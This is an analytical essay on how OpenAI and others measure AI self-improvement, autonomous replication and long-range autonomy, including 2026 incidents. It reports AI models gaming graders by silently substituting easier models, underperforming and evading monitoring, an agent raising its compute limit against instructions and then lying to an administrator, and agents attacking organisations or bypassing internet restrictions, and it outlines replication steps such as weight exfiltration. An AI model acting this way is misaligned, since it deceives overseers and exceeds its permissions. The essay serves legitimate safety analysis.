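| August 2025 | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs, SWE-Lancer, MLE-bench, PaperBench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
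| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs, MLE-bench-30, PaperBench-10, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench, research debugging |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Research debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same five tests as GPT-5.6 Sol |

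OpenAI used none of o3's five tests on Astra. MLE-bench stayed in use longest, but OpenAI changed its competitions and eventually its scoring. Both o3 and Astra are below High, but without a common scale, readers can't tell how much closer Astra is to that level.

OpenAI says it replaced the older tests because Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, OpenAI-Proof Q&A had faults, and newer models can attempt more realistic tasks from beginning to end. But when it released Astra, OpenAI was also retiring two biological tests, and it reported Astra's scores on them one last time alongside the new tests. Doing the same with PaperBench or OpenAI-Proof Q&A would have let readers compare at least two generations of models on both the old tests and the new ones.

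### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether a model can explain what went wrong in a real research project. OpenAI took the 20 problems from bottlenecks that each delayed a major project by at least a day, some of which affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

The model gets a computer with the relevant code and the records of the experiment. It has to find the cause of a problem such as an unexpected drop in performance, a strange pattern in the training measurements or a subtle programming error. For instance, a new model might learn more slowly than its predecessor because a small software change made it see some training examples twice. An engineer would have to notice the slowdown, rule out many harmless differences between the two runs and find the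 change responsible.

OpenAI reports pass@1 but does not say in its description who or what judges whether an explanation is correct. This omission is significant because a diagnosis, unlike a code change that either passes or fails its tests, can be partly right.

Scores were very low. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the best known score by March 2026 was 8.33%, or fewer than two of the 20 problems. That score could come from five successes in 60 attempts, if the model tried each problem three times.

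OpenAI relied on this test and three others when it ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.2-Codex. By September 2026 it had stopped using the test because a review found that models could not solve some of the problems under the test conditions. OpenAI does not describe the faults, but the records might, for example, have lacked the information needed for a diagnosis.

The fault in the test therefore partly explains the low scores and, as with o3-mini's tool calls, made the models look less capable than they were. The scores would probably still have been low without it. If half of the 20 problems were impossible, a model that scored 8.33% solved about 17% of the others. A score of 8.33% would be close to the practical maximum only if about 18 of the problems were impossible, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the fault affected "some problems".

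### The tests that replaced it

The research debugging test is the closest successor to OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Its 41 bugs took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In its six alignment tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehavior or a faulty training environment that OpenAI had found in a real experiment, with no hint about what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, because it often involves searching through a lot of information but does not require new infrastructure.

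The other four tests ask for an improvement that a computer can measure:

- **KernelGen 1P:** The agent writes kernels, small programs that perform calculations on a specialized chip, for hardware that OpenAI designed itself. The kernels have to be correct and run faster than a baseline.
- **NanoGPT:** The agent speeds up the training of a small language model on one GPU without lowering the quality that the model has to reach.
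- **PostTrainBench Lite:** The agent has five hours and one GPU to improve an existing open-source model on a particular benchmark. It chooses the data and the training method.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** The agent solves 72 machine learning competition problems, including new ones from 2025 and 2026, and can check its score on the hidden test data up to three times.

The scoring of NanoGPT shows how the same number of points can represent very different gains. The score is

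(baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

so a score of 50% means that training runs twice as fast. The best human solution scored 72.38%, which means it needed 27.62% of the original time and ran 3.6 times as fast. To score 80%, an agent would have to make training five times as fast, and a score of 90% would require a tenfold speedup. Small differences near the top therefore represent large improvements.

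PostTrainBench Lite measures how much of the gap the agent closes between the base model it receives and an instruction-trained reference version. If the base model scores 20%, the reference scores 70% and the agent's version scores 50%, the agent has closed 30 of the 50 points and gets 0.6. The agent can't get more than 1, even if its version beats the reference. This limit would hide an agent that trains models better than the people who made the reference, which is the kind of result that should worry OpenAI most.

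MLE-Bench Revised no longer awards medals. It ranks a solution against strong ones that OpenAI generated by giving a system extra computing power at test time. This avoids the problem of old leaderboards but removes the direct comparison with people, so the percentile does not show how the agent would compare with an engineer.

The new tests are much closer to AI research than repairing websites was. They still give the agent a defined problem, and four of the five also give it a score to raise. That is reasonable for judging High, since an engineer's assistant usually works on problems that somebody else has chosen. It is less suitable for Critical, because choosing a research direction is a large part of a scientist's job. OpenAI has separate biological tests for High and Critical, but it doesn't divide its list of self-improvement tests this way.

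### Why OpenAI placed Astra below High

OpenAI made its latest known self-improvement determination on September 3, 2026, when it placed GPT-6 Astra below High. It cited the debugging score as evidence, noting that Astra still failed some tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days. Astra performed strongly on KernelGen and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI cautioned that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model.

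These reasons support the rating only weakly. A mid-career engineer would not solve every hard bug either, and OpenAI gives no human score on the 41 tasks. An engineer working as an assistant does not usually need to be able to run a frontier training project alone. Version 2 defines the High threshold by impact, and a model could have that impact by being fast, cheap and always available, even if it were weaker than an engineer on the hardest problems. OpenAI's December 2025 summary of the threshold, as equivalence to "a performant mid-career research engineer", makes it sound like a level of skill.

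OpenAI presents only its own tests in the self-improvement assessment, while for biology and cybersecurity the same card also describes tests by outside organizations. The difference is understandable, since outside testing on internal research problems would require OpenAI to share its code. But it means that no independent tests support the self-improvement rating.

Low scores would also be misleading if a model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The experiments don't show that Astra did so in its self-improvement tests, and in OpenAI's alignment tests, it was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Still, the result weakens any argument that depends on a score falling just short of a threshold.

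A High rating would have changed little about Astra's release. It would have required only security controls, which the framework already requires for a model rated High in biology. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had a strong motive to avoid the rating, but it also means that a High rating does little to prepare for a Critical rating.

OpenAI's use of its own models provides another kind of evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behavior. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said that previously "this is something that a team of senior researchers may have worked on". A person had still specified much of the work, since the prompt covered the training settings, the choice of GPUs, how to launch the scripts and how to verify the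 run. This is also a single example that OpenAI chose to present, so it is not evidence of how often such attempts fail.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. "Supervising" could mean anything from watching for crashes to deciding what to change, so the statement is hard to convert into hours of researchers' time. Unlike the five tests, though, it describes the real activity that the High threshold is about.

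### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced its automated research intern in *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026, three days after it released Astra. The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI based its judgment of the system on its own measurements.

The claim does not contradict the rating, because an intern is less experienced than a mid-career engineer and needs more supervision. A system that can do a certain kind of task also may not help every researcher at the company as much as a capable human assistant would. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

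However, the two standards are closer than the job titles suggest. A good engineering assistant spends much of the week on well-defined tasks that take a few days, and human assistants need intervention too. Suppose an agent finishes eight hours of work after a researcher spends 30 minutes correcting it. The researcher has saved seven and a half hours. If the researcher instead spends six hours finding the agent's mistakes, most of that saving is lost. Both tasks count equally towards the share of tasks that need intervention.

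To decide whether the intern qualifies as High, OpenAI would need to estimate how much researchers achieve with it compared with 2024, accounting for the time they spend checking its work and the projects it makes possible. It could, for example, randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without the intern. Without such an estimate, it is reasonable to think that OpenAI is approaching High, but not to conclude that its rating was wrong.

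The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would be much more relevant to the Critical threshold, but it would meet the leading indicator only if it were better than human scientists.

### Anthropic's measures of acceleration

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure AI's effect on its own research more directly. It asks technical staff how much Claude increases their productivity, estimates how much of its research Claude leads, and looks for signs that its overall progress has accelerated. All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

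Staff surveys cover real work, including the parts that no benchmark captures. But the answers depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. People may remember the times a model finished a task in minutes and forget the afternoons they spent correcting it. They may also count tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

Even accurate answers would overstate the effect on research if AI speeds up people's work but not experiments. Suppose researchers' work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes up the other half. If AI doubles the researchers' speed, the project takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of the original time, so progress is only 1.33 times as fast.

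Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model could overstate how much another version of itself contributed. A consistent bias would distort the size of the share more than its trend, unless Anthropic changed the rating model.

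The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but research need not have sped up to the same extent. If Claude took over 26% of the existing work and did it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower if much of what Claude leads is additional work of little value.

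This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that it has not seen a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical threshold is also based on overall progress, but a change in pace takes time to detect because a company releases only a few generations of models a year and one quick release could be luck. A faster pace also would not prove that AI had caused it. A company that doubled its computing power and hired more researchers in the same year would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of its models.

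Anthropic's results show that a company can publish estimates of AI's effect on its own research. OpenAI's definition of High calls for this kind of estimate, which its test scores do not provide. Anthropic's results cannot be used to decide OpenAI's rating, however, because the two companies use different models and organize their work differently.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates the time horizon by running the model on tasks of many lengths.

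In April 2025, OpenAI summarized METR's time horizon estimate for o3 as about an hour and a half. METR had spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini, and counted successes achieved by tampering with the scoring as failures. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes using a revised set of tasks. A correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

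METR then ran out of long tasks, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. The estimate is the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, that length is beyond the longest tasks, and a few successes or failures among them can change the estimate a lot.

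METR had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 it judged that its estimates of the model's time horizon were not robust, so they cannot show whether Sol was close to High or far from it. There is no known METR time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. METR's time horizons were the most informative independent measure for o3, but they are of little use for the models whose ratings now matter most.

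Even a reliable horizon would need careful interpretation. A model that succeeds half of the time may be good enough for work that is easy to check, but not for a long experiment in which an unnoticed error wastes weeks of computing. METR's tasks also have to be self-contained so that different people and models can attempt them, whereas an assistant at OpenAI has to understand an existing project and its goals. A two-day horizon would suggest that a model could do some of an engineer's work, but it would not measure how much faster the engineer's colleagues would make progress.

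Extending the measure to longer tasks takes a lot of human time because people have to do the tasks first. A 16-hour task takes a skilled person two working days, and a 160-hour task takes about a month. If three people each attempted 20 of the 160-hour tasks, the baseline alone would take 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

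## What became of tests for replication and long-range autonomy

OpenAI used to test some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines and pay for them. It called the test "agentic tasks" and reported it in the model autonomy section of its system cards, including those of September 2024 and February 2025. Models did well on the smaller tasks in the set, but no known card records a model completing any of the main tasks. OpenAI then stopped reporting the test, and most published measurements of replication skills have since come from outside the company.

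### The main tasks and their subtasks

In its September 2024 card, OpenAI described autonomous replication and adaptation as a process in which models "acquire intelligence by acquiring more resources in the real world". This definition is strange because renting a second server lets a model run more copies of itself but does not make it smarter. For the test, OpenAI chose steps that a highly autonomous model should be able to perform before it becomes dangerous, so failing them was a reason to think that a model was still safe.

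There were three main tasks. OpenAI does not explain how each one relates to replication, but the likely connections are fairly easy to see.

| Main task | What the model had to do | Likely connection to replication |
|---|---|---|
| Load Mistral 7B in Docker | Set up a server that runs Mistral 7B, a small open model, inside a container (a package with everything a program needs) | Running a copy of a model on a new machine |
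| OpenAI API proxy | Write a web server that gives users access to a language model and authenticates their requests through the Bitcoin network | Selling a service without a bank account |
| Buy GPU | Register with a cloud provider and start a machine with an A100, a powerful AI chip | Getting a machine to run on |

The September results also cover eight subtasks, which were simpler versions of the main tasks or single steps from them. They included starting a container, creating a Bitcoin wallet, finding the key to a paid online service and generating text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Two others were easier versions of the proxy.

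For most of the tasks, the model worked on a Linux machine through a simple scaffold that ran the Python commands in its answers. To rent the GPU, it used a web browser through software from Ranger, a testing company. The software gave the model a simplified version of each page, sometimes with a screenshot, and the model chose what to do next.

OpenAI classified the agentic tasks as "basic software engineering tasks related to fraud and resource acquisition". A model that passed all of them would still have had to find customers, keep its accounts open and avoid people trying to shut it down.

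### Why OpenAI rejected some automatic passes

o1-preview and o1-mini did well on the subtasks but could not complete the main tasks. The automatic grader had passed some of their attempts at the proxy and the Docker task, so OpenAI inspected all of these attempts by hand. It found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several attempts, for example, a model had loaded an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count these attempts as passes.

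An automatic check can easily miss a substitution like this. If the grader only sends the server a question and looks for a reply in the right format, a much weaker model will pass. But the substitution matters for replication, because a model that can install only a weaker one has not copied itself.

OpenAI had seen similar false passes with GPT-4o and reported them again for o3-mini in January 2025. The reports do not show why the models took these shortcuts. They may have been unable to get Mistral 7B running, or they may have just done whatever would satisfy the check. In the second case, a model would be more capable than its score suggests but less trustworthy, because it hid that it had not done the job.

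Inspecting the passes by hand made the results more accurate but could only lower the scores. OpenAI does not say whether it also read the failed attempts. If the grader had wrongly rejected a working server, perhaps because of a small difference in format, the error might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's pull-request test had grading errors of this kind.

Refusals also affected the scores. After safety training, o1-preview often refused to build the proxy because the task involved reproducing OpenAI's own service. For o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI plotted only the higher of each model's scores from before and after safety training, to make the chart easier to read. The higher score is also more relevant to a test of dangerous capability, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would try to get around its refusals.

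OpenAI ran 100 trials of each task. If a model fails all 100 independent trials, its true success rate is probably below 3%, so the models are unlikely to have failed the main tasks just because small errors accumulated. A model with an 80% chance of completing each step of a five-step task would still complete the whole task about a third of the time. More likely, each main task had at least one part that the models could almost never do with the tools they had.

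### The cards between January and April 2025

After the o3-mini system card, OpenAI released two more that included the agentic tasks. The *Deep research System Card* covers an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* covers a general-purpose model.

| Card | Reported result on the agentic tasks |
|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Strong on subtasks; no main task passed |
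| o3-mini, January 31, 2025 | Stronger on subtasks than on main tasks; no main task passed |
| Deep research, February 25, 2025 | Much better than o1 and o3-mini on subtasks; nothing said about the main tasks |
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | 40% overall, "38% lower than deep research"; nothing said about the main tasks |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | Test absent |

If "38% lower" means 38 percentage points, deep research scored about 78%. In January, OpenAI calculated the overall score by averaging a model's results across the tasks. It also removed a browser question that month because of problems with execution time. If that question was one of the 11 tasks in the September results, ten remained, and a model that did all eight subtasks perfectly but failed both main tasks would score 80%. So deep research could have scored 78% by succeeding almost every time on the subtasks, without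 completing a main task.

It is also possible that deep research completed one of the main tasks. OpenAI does not say how its score was divided. It also notes in this card that a browser question was removed, but does not make clear whether this was a second one. OpenAI's last explicit statement that models had failed the main tasks is therefore about o3-mini. Deep research was much better at the subtasks, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it also failed the main tasks.

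GPT-4.5 scored 25% before safety training and 40% after it. Safety training normally lowers scores on tests like this by making models refuse more often. OpenAI does not explain the increase, but the two versions were trained differently, and the released one may have been better at following instructions.

In April, OpenAI dropped the agentic tasks from its card for o3 and o4-mini without explanation. The most likely reason is the new framework, published the day before the card, which made replication a Research Category. Research Categories do not require a test before release. The card's old autonomy section had also become a section on AI self-improvement. Trouble with the browser questions may have contributed, but it would not explain why OpenAI also dropped the proxy and the Docker task, which did not need a browser.

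OpenAI reported the interview test once more in April because it still fit the category, even though models had already answered nearly all of its coding questions. The agentic tasks included problems that no model was known to have solved, so they could still have shown whether o3 was more capable than earlier models. If OpenAI dropped the agentic tasks because the category had changed, then that change led it to drop the more informative of the two tests.

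The agentic tasks had not determined the autonomy ratings either. When OpenAI rated deep research Medium, it pointed to SWE-bench Verified in particular, as it had for o3-mini. That benchmark tests whether a model can repair existing software, which has little to do with acquiring resources. The results from the agentic tasks are now a poor guide to current models, and OpenAI is not known to have published newer scores on them.

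### What the o3 card reported instead

The o3 card still contains evidence about autonomous action, but most of it is outside the self-improvement section. METR measured o3's general autonomy and found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that testing a model only after training can give limited assurance, since the model might be hiding some of its abilities.

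Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, gave an agent an urgent training job that needed more than its 100 credits of computing power, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about this, the agent claimed to have stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success.

In this small case, the model acquired resources against instructions, then lied to the person responsible for oversight. OpenAI's agentic tasks could not have revealed this behavior, because they measured whether a model could acquire resources when told to. However, Apollo strongly pushes models toward a goal in such tests, so the example does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Apollo thought that o3 and o4-mini were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but that smaller harms were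 possible without proper monitoring.

OpenAI also introduced a test called Cyber Range, in which a model must plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. It partly tests long-range autonomy, since the model must explore, choose its own steps and combine them without knowing the weaknesses in advance. The first version had two scenarios. No model could solve either one without help or with a rough plan, but o3 and o4-mini solved both when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code.

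OpenAI concluded that the two models did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations. It kept this kind of test, and by early 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex was passing 80% of the company's simulated network attacks. OpenAI could therefore use its cybersecurity tests to track improvements in one form of long-range autonomy, but the tests did not measure whether a model could support itself with honest work or keep copies of itself running.

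### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had early access to o3 and o4-mini to assess their autonomy, among other things. OpenAI's card does not report what it found. In the same month, the institute's researchers published their own test, which Mowshowitz cited when he objected to OpenAI's new categories. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), in *RepliBench*, divided replication into four areas:

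- obtaining money and computing power
- copying model weights out of the place where the developer keeps them
- installing a working copy on another machine
- keeping that copy running for a long time

The test has 86 tasks in 20 families, many of which include easier and harder versions of the same problem. It covers replication much more fully than OpenAI's agentic tasks did. For example, OpenAI's three main tasks did not include keeping a copy running for a long time.

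Black and colleagues tested five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families with ten attempts at each task, and on nine families when given the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat, but that replication could soon become possible if they improved in those areas or had human help.

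Allowing ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are reasonable for writing an installation script but not for an identity check, where a failed attempt could get an account blocked.

Success in separate areas also does not show that a model can do everything in sequence. A model that succeeded in each of the four areas 60% of the time would complete all four about 13% of the time. The figure could be higher if the model could fix its mistakes, or lower if an error in one stage caused problems later. Testing the whole sequence would measure this better, but it would come closer to creating the danger the testers want to avoid.

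The institute later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests used controlled, simplified settings, so a model that tried to escape would not necessarily succeed 60% of the time. Real companies investigate suspicious accounts, and somebody would probably be trying to find and delete the copies. The figure also describes models from 2025, so it probably understates what the best models of late 2026 could do in the same tests.

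Even so, the results weaken OpenAI's case for treating replication as too immature to track. The institute's tests covered a plausible sequence of steps and were sensitive enough to show progress from one year to the next, which is at least as much as the early self-improvement tests did. They cannot show how a population of self-supporting copies would go on to cause severe harm, so OpenAI's claim of immaturity is more reasonable about the path to harm than about whether replication can be measured.

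### Long-range autonomy and High cybersecurity

Long-range autonomy has no threshold of its own, but it still appears in the rules for cybersecurity. For a model rated High in that category, OpenAI lists security controls to protect the model, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Such deployment would include giving many OpenAI employees access to a model as an agent.

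In the neighboring column of the same table, the framework describes the danger that models could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so prevent the company from tracking every other risk. It says this danger arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but does not make clear whether that condition also applies to the safeguards.

Read strictly, the list of safeguards contains no exception for models that lack long-range autonomy, so every model with a High cybersecurity rating needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. This reading also gives the cybersecurity rule a separate purpose. OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy is already to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High, so a cybersecurity rule that applied only to models with long-range autonomy would largely repeat it. This argument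 is not decisive, because that response is only a possible future step, while the cybersecurity rule is in force.

On a looser reading, the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's general procedure is to identify the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm, then choose safeguards for each. If the only misalignment danger listed for cybersecurity requires long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy does not pose the danger and would not need safeguards against it, however good the model was at hacking.

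In practice, the two readings differ in who bears the burden of proof. The framework lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously, and it lists tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On the strict reading, OpenAI cannot make this argument without such tests, so it would have to show instead that the model reliably has good values or follows instructions, that oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the system around the model prevents it from causing the harm. On the looser reading, OpenAI doesn't have to do anything until somebody establishes that the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI has no obligation to test for it.

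A missing test therefore leads to more safeguards under the strict reading than under the looser one. The strict reading is better safety policy and seems closer to the requirement's wording. The rule would still be workable, because a company could meet it by showing that a model lacks autonomy.

That would have been hard to show for a frontier model by 2026, when METR's tasks were no longer long enough to measure the strongest models properly. OpenAI would have had to rely mainly on good behavior, oversight or restrictions on the system. To test restrictions, the framework suggests "canary evaluations", which measure whether a model can get past weaker versions of the real controls. If it can, OpenAI would learn that the real controls might also be at risk before a model defeats them.

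### Unauthorized actions in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents did things their developers had not authorized. METR's August investigation found that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. OpenAI agents also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run.

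These incidents are strong evidence that long-range autonomy can lead to harm. In the Hugging Face incident, people had started the evaluation but had not told the agents to attack the company. Explaining how agents could attack an organization outside their assigned environment no longer requires a hypothetical chain of causes.

The harm still fell far short of the framework's standard for severe harm. But the incidents make it hard to defend OpenAI's April 2025 judgment about long-range autonomy in late 2026, even though they don't prove it was wrong at the time, when OpenAI's models were much weaker and it had less experience with large numbers of agents. OpenAI can now study real cases, including which restrictions failed and how long it took people to notice.

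The evidence about replication is weaker. The public accounts of these incidents do not describe a model that kept copies of itself running outside its developer's control, paid for its own servers and resisted shutdown. A breach that depends on hacking may not count toward autonomous replication, because the definition excludes harm that uses capabilities from the Tracked Categories. OpenAI could still reasonably say that the threat model for replication is incomplete.

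The incidents also show that models can be dangerous during evaluations and training, which the framework's rules for High cybersecurity may not cover. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches happened during evaluations, and the September incident happened during training. The framework requires misalignment safeguards at High for large-scale internal deployment, but it does not specify whether a large evaluation counts as one. OpenAI's August monitoring rules are better suited to this problem because they apply to evaluations and reinforcement learning runs whether or not the model has been deployed.

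Bringing back the agentic tasks would not have been enough to predict these events. Those tasks measured whether a model could rent a machine or set up a server when asked, and RepliBench also measures ability. In 2026 the agents used abilities that their developers had wanted to measure, but they used them on targets or beyond limits that the developers had not authorized. To estimate that risk, testers also need to know how often a capable model will exceed its instructions when doing so helps it finish a task, as the agent did in Apollo's experiment with the computing credits.
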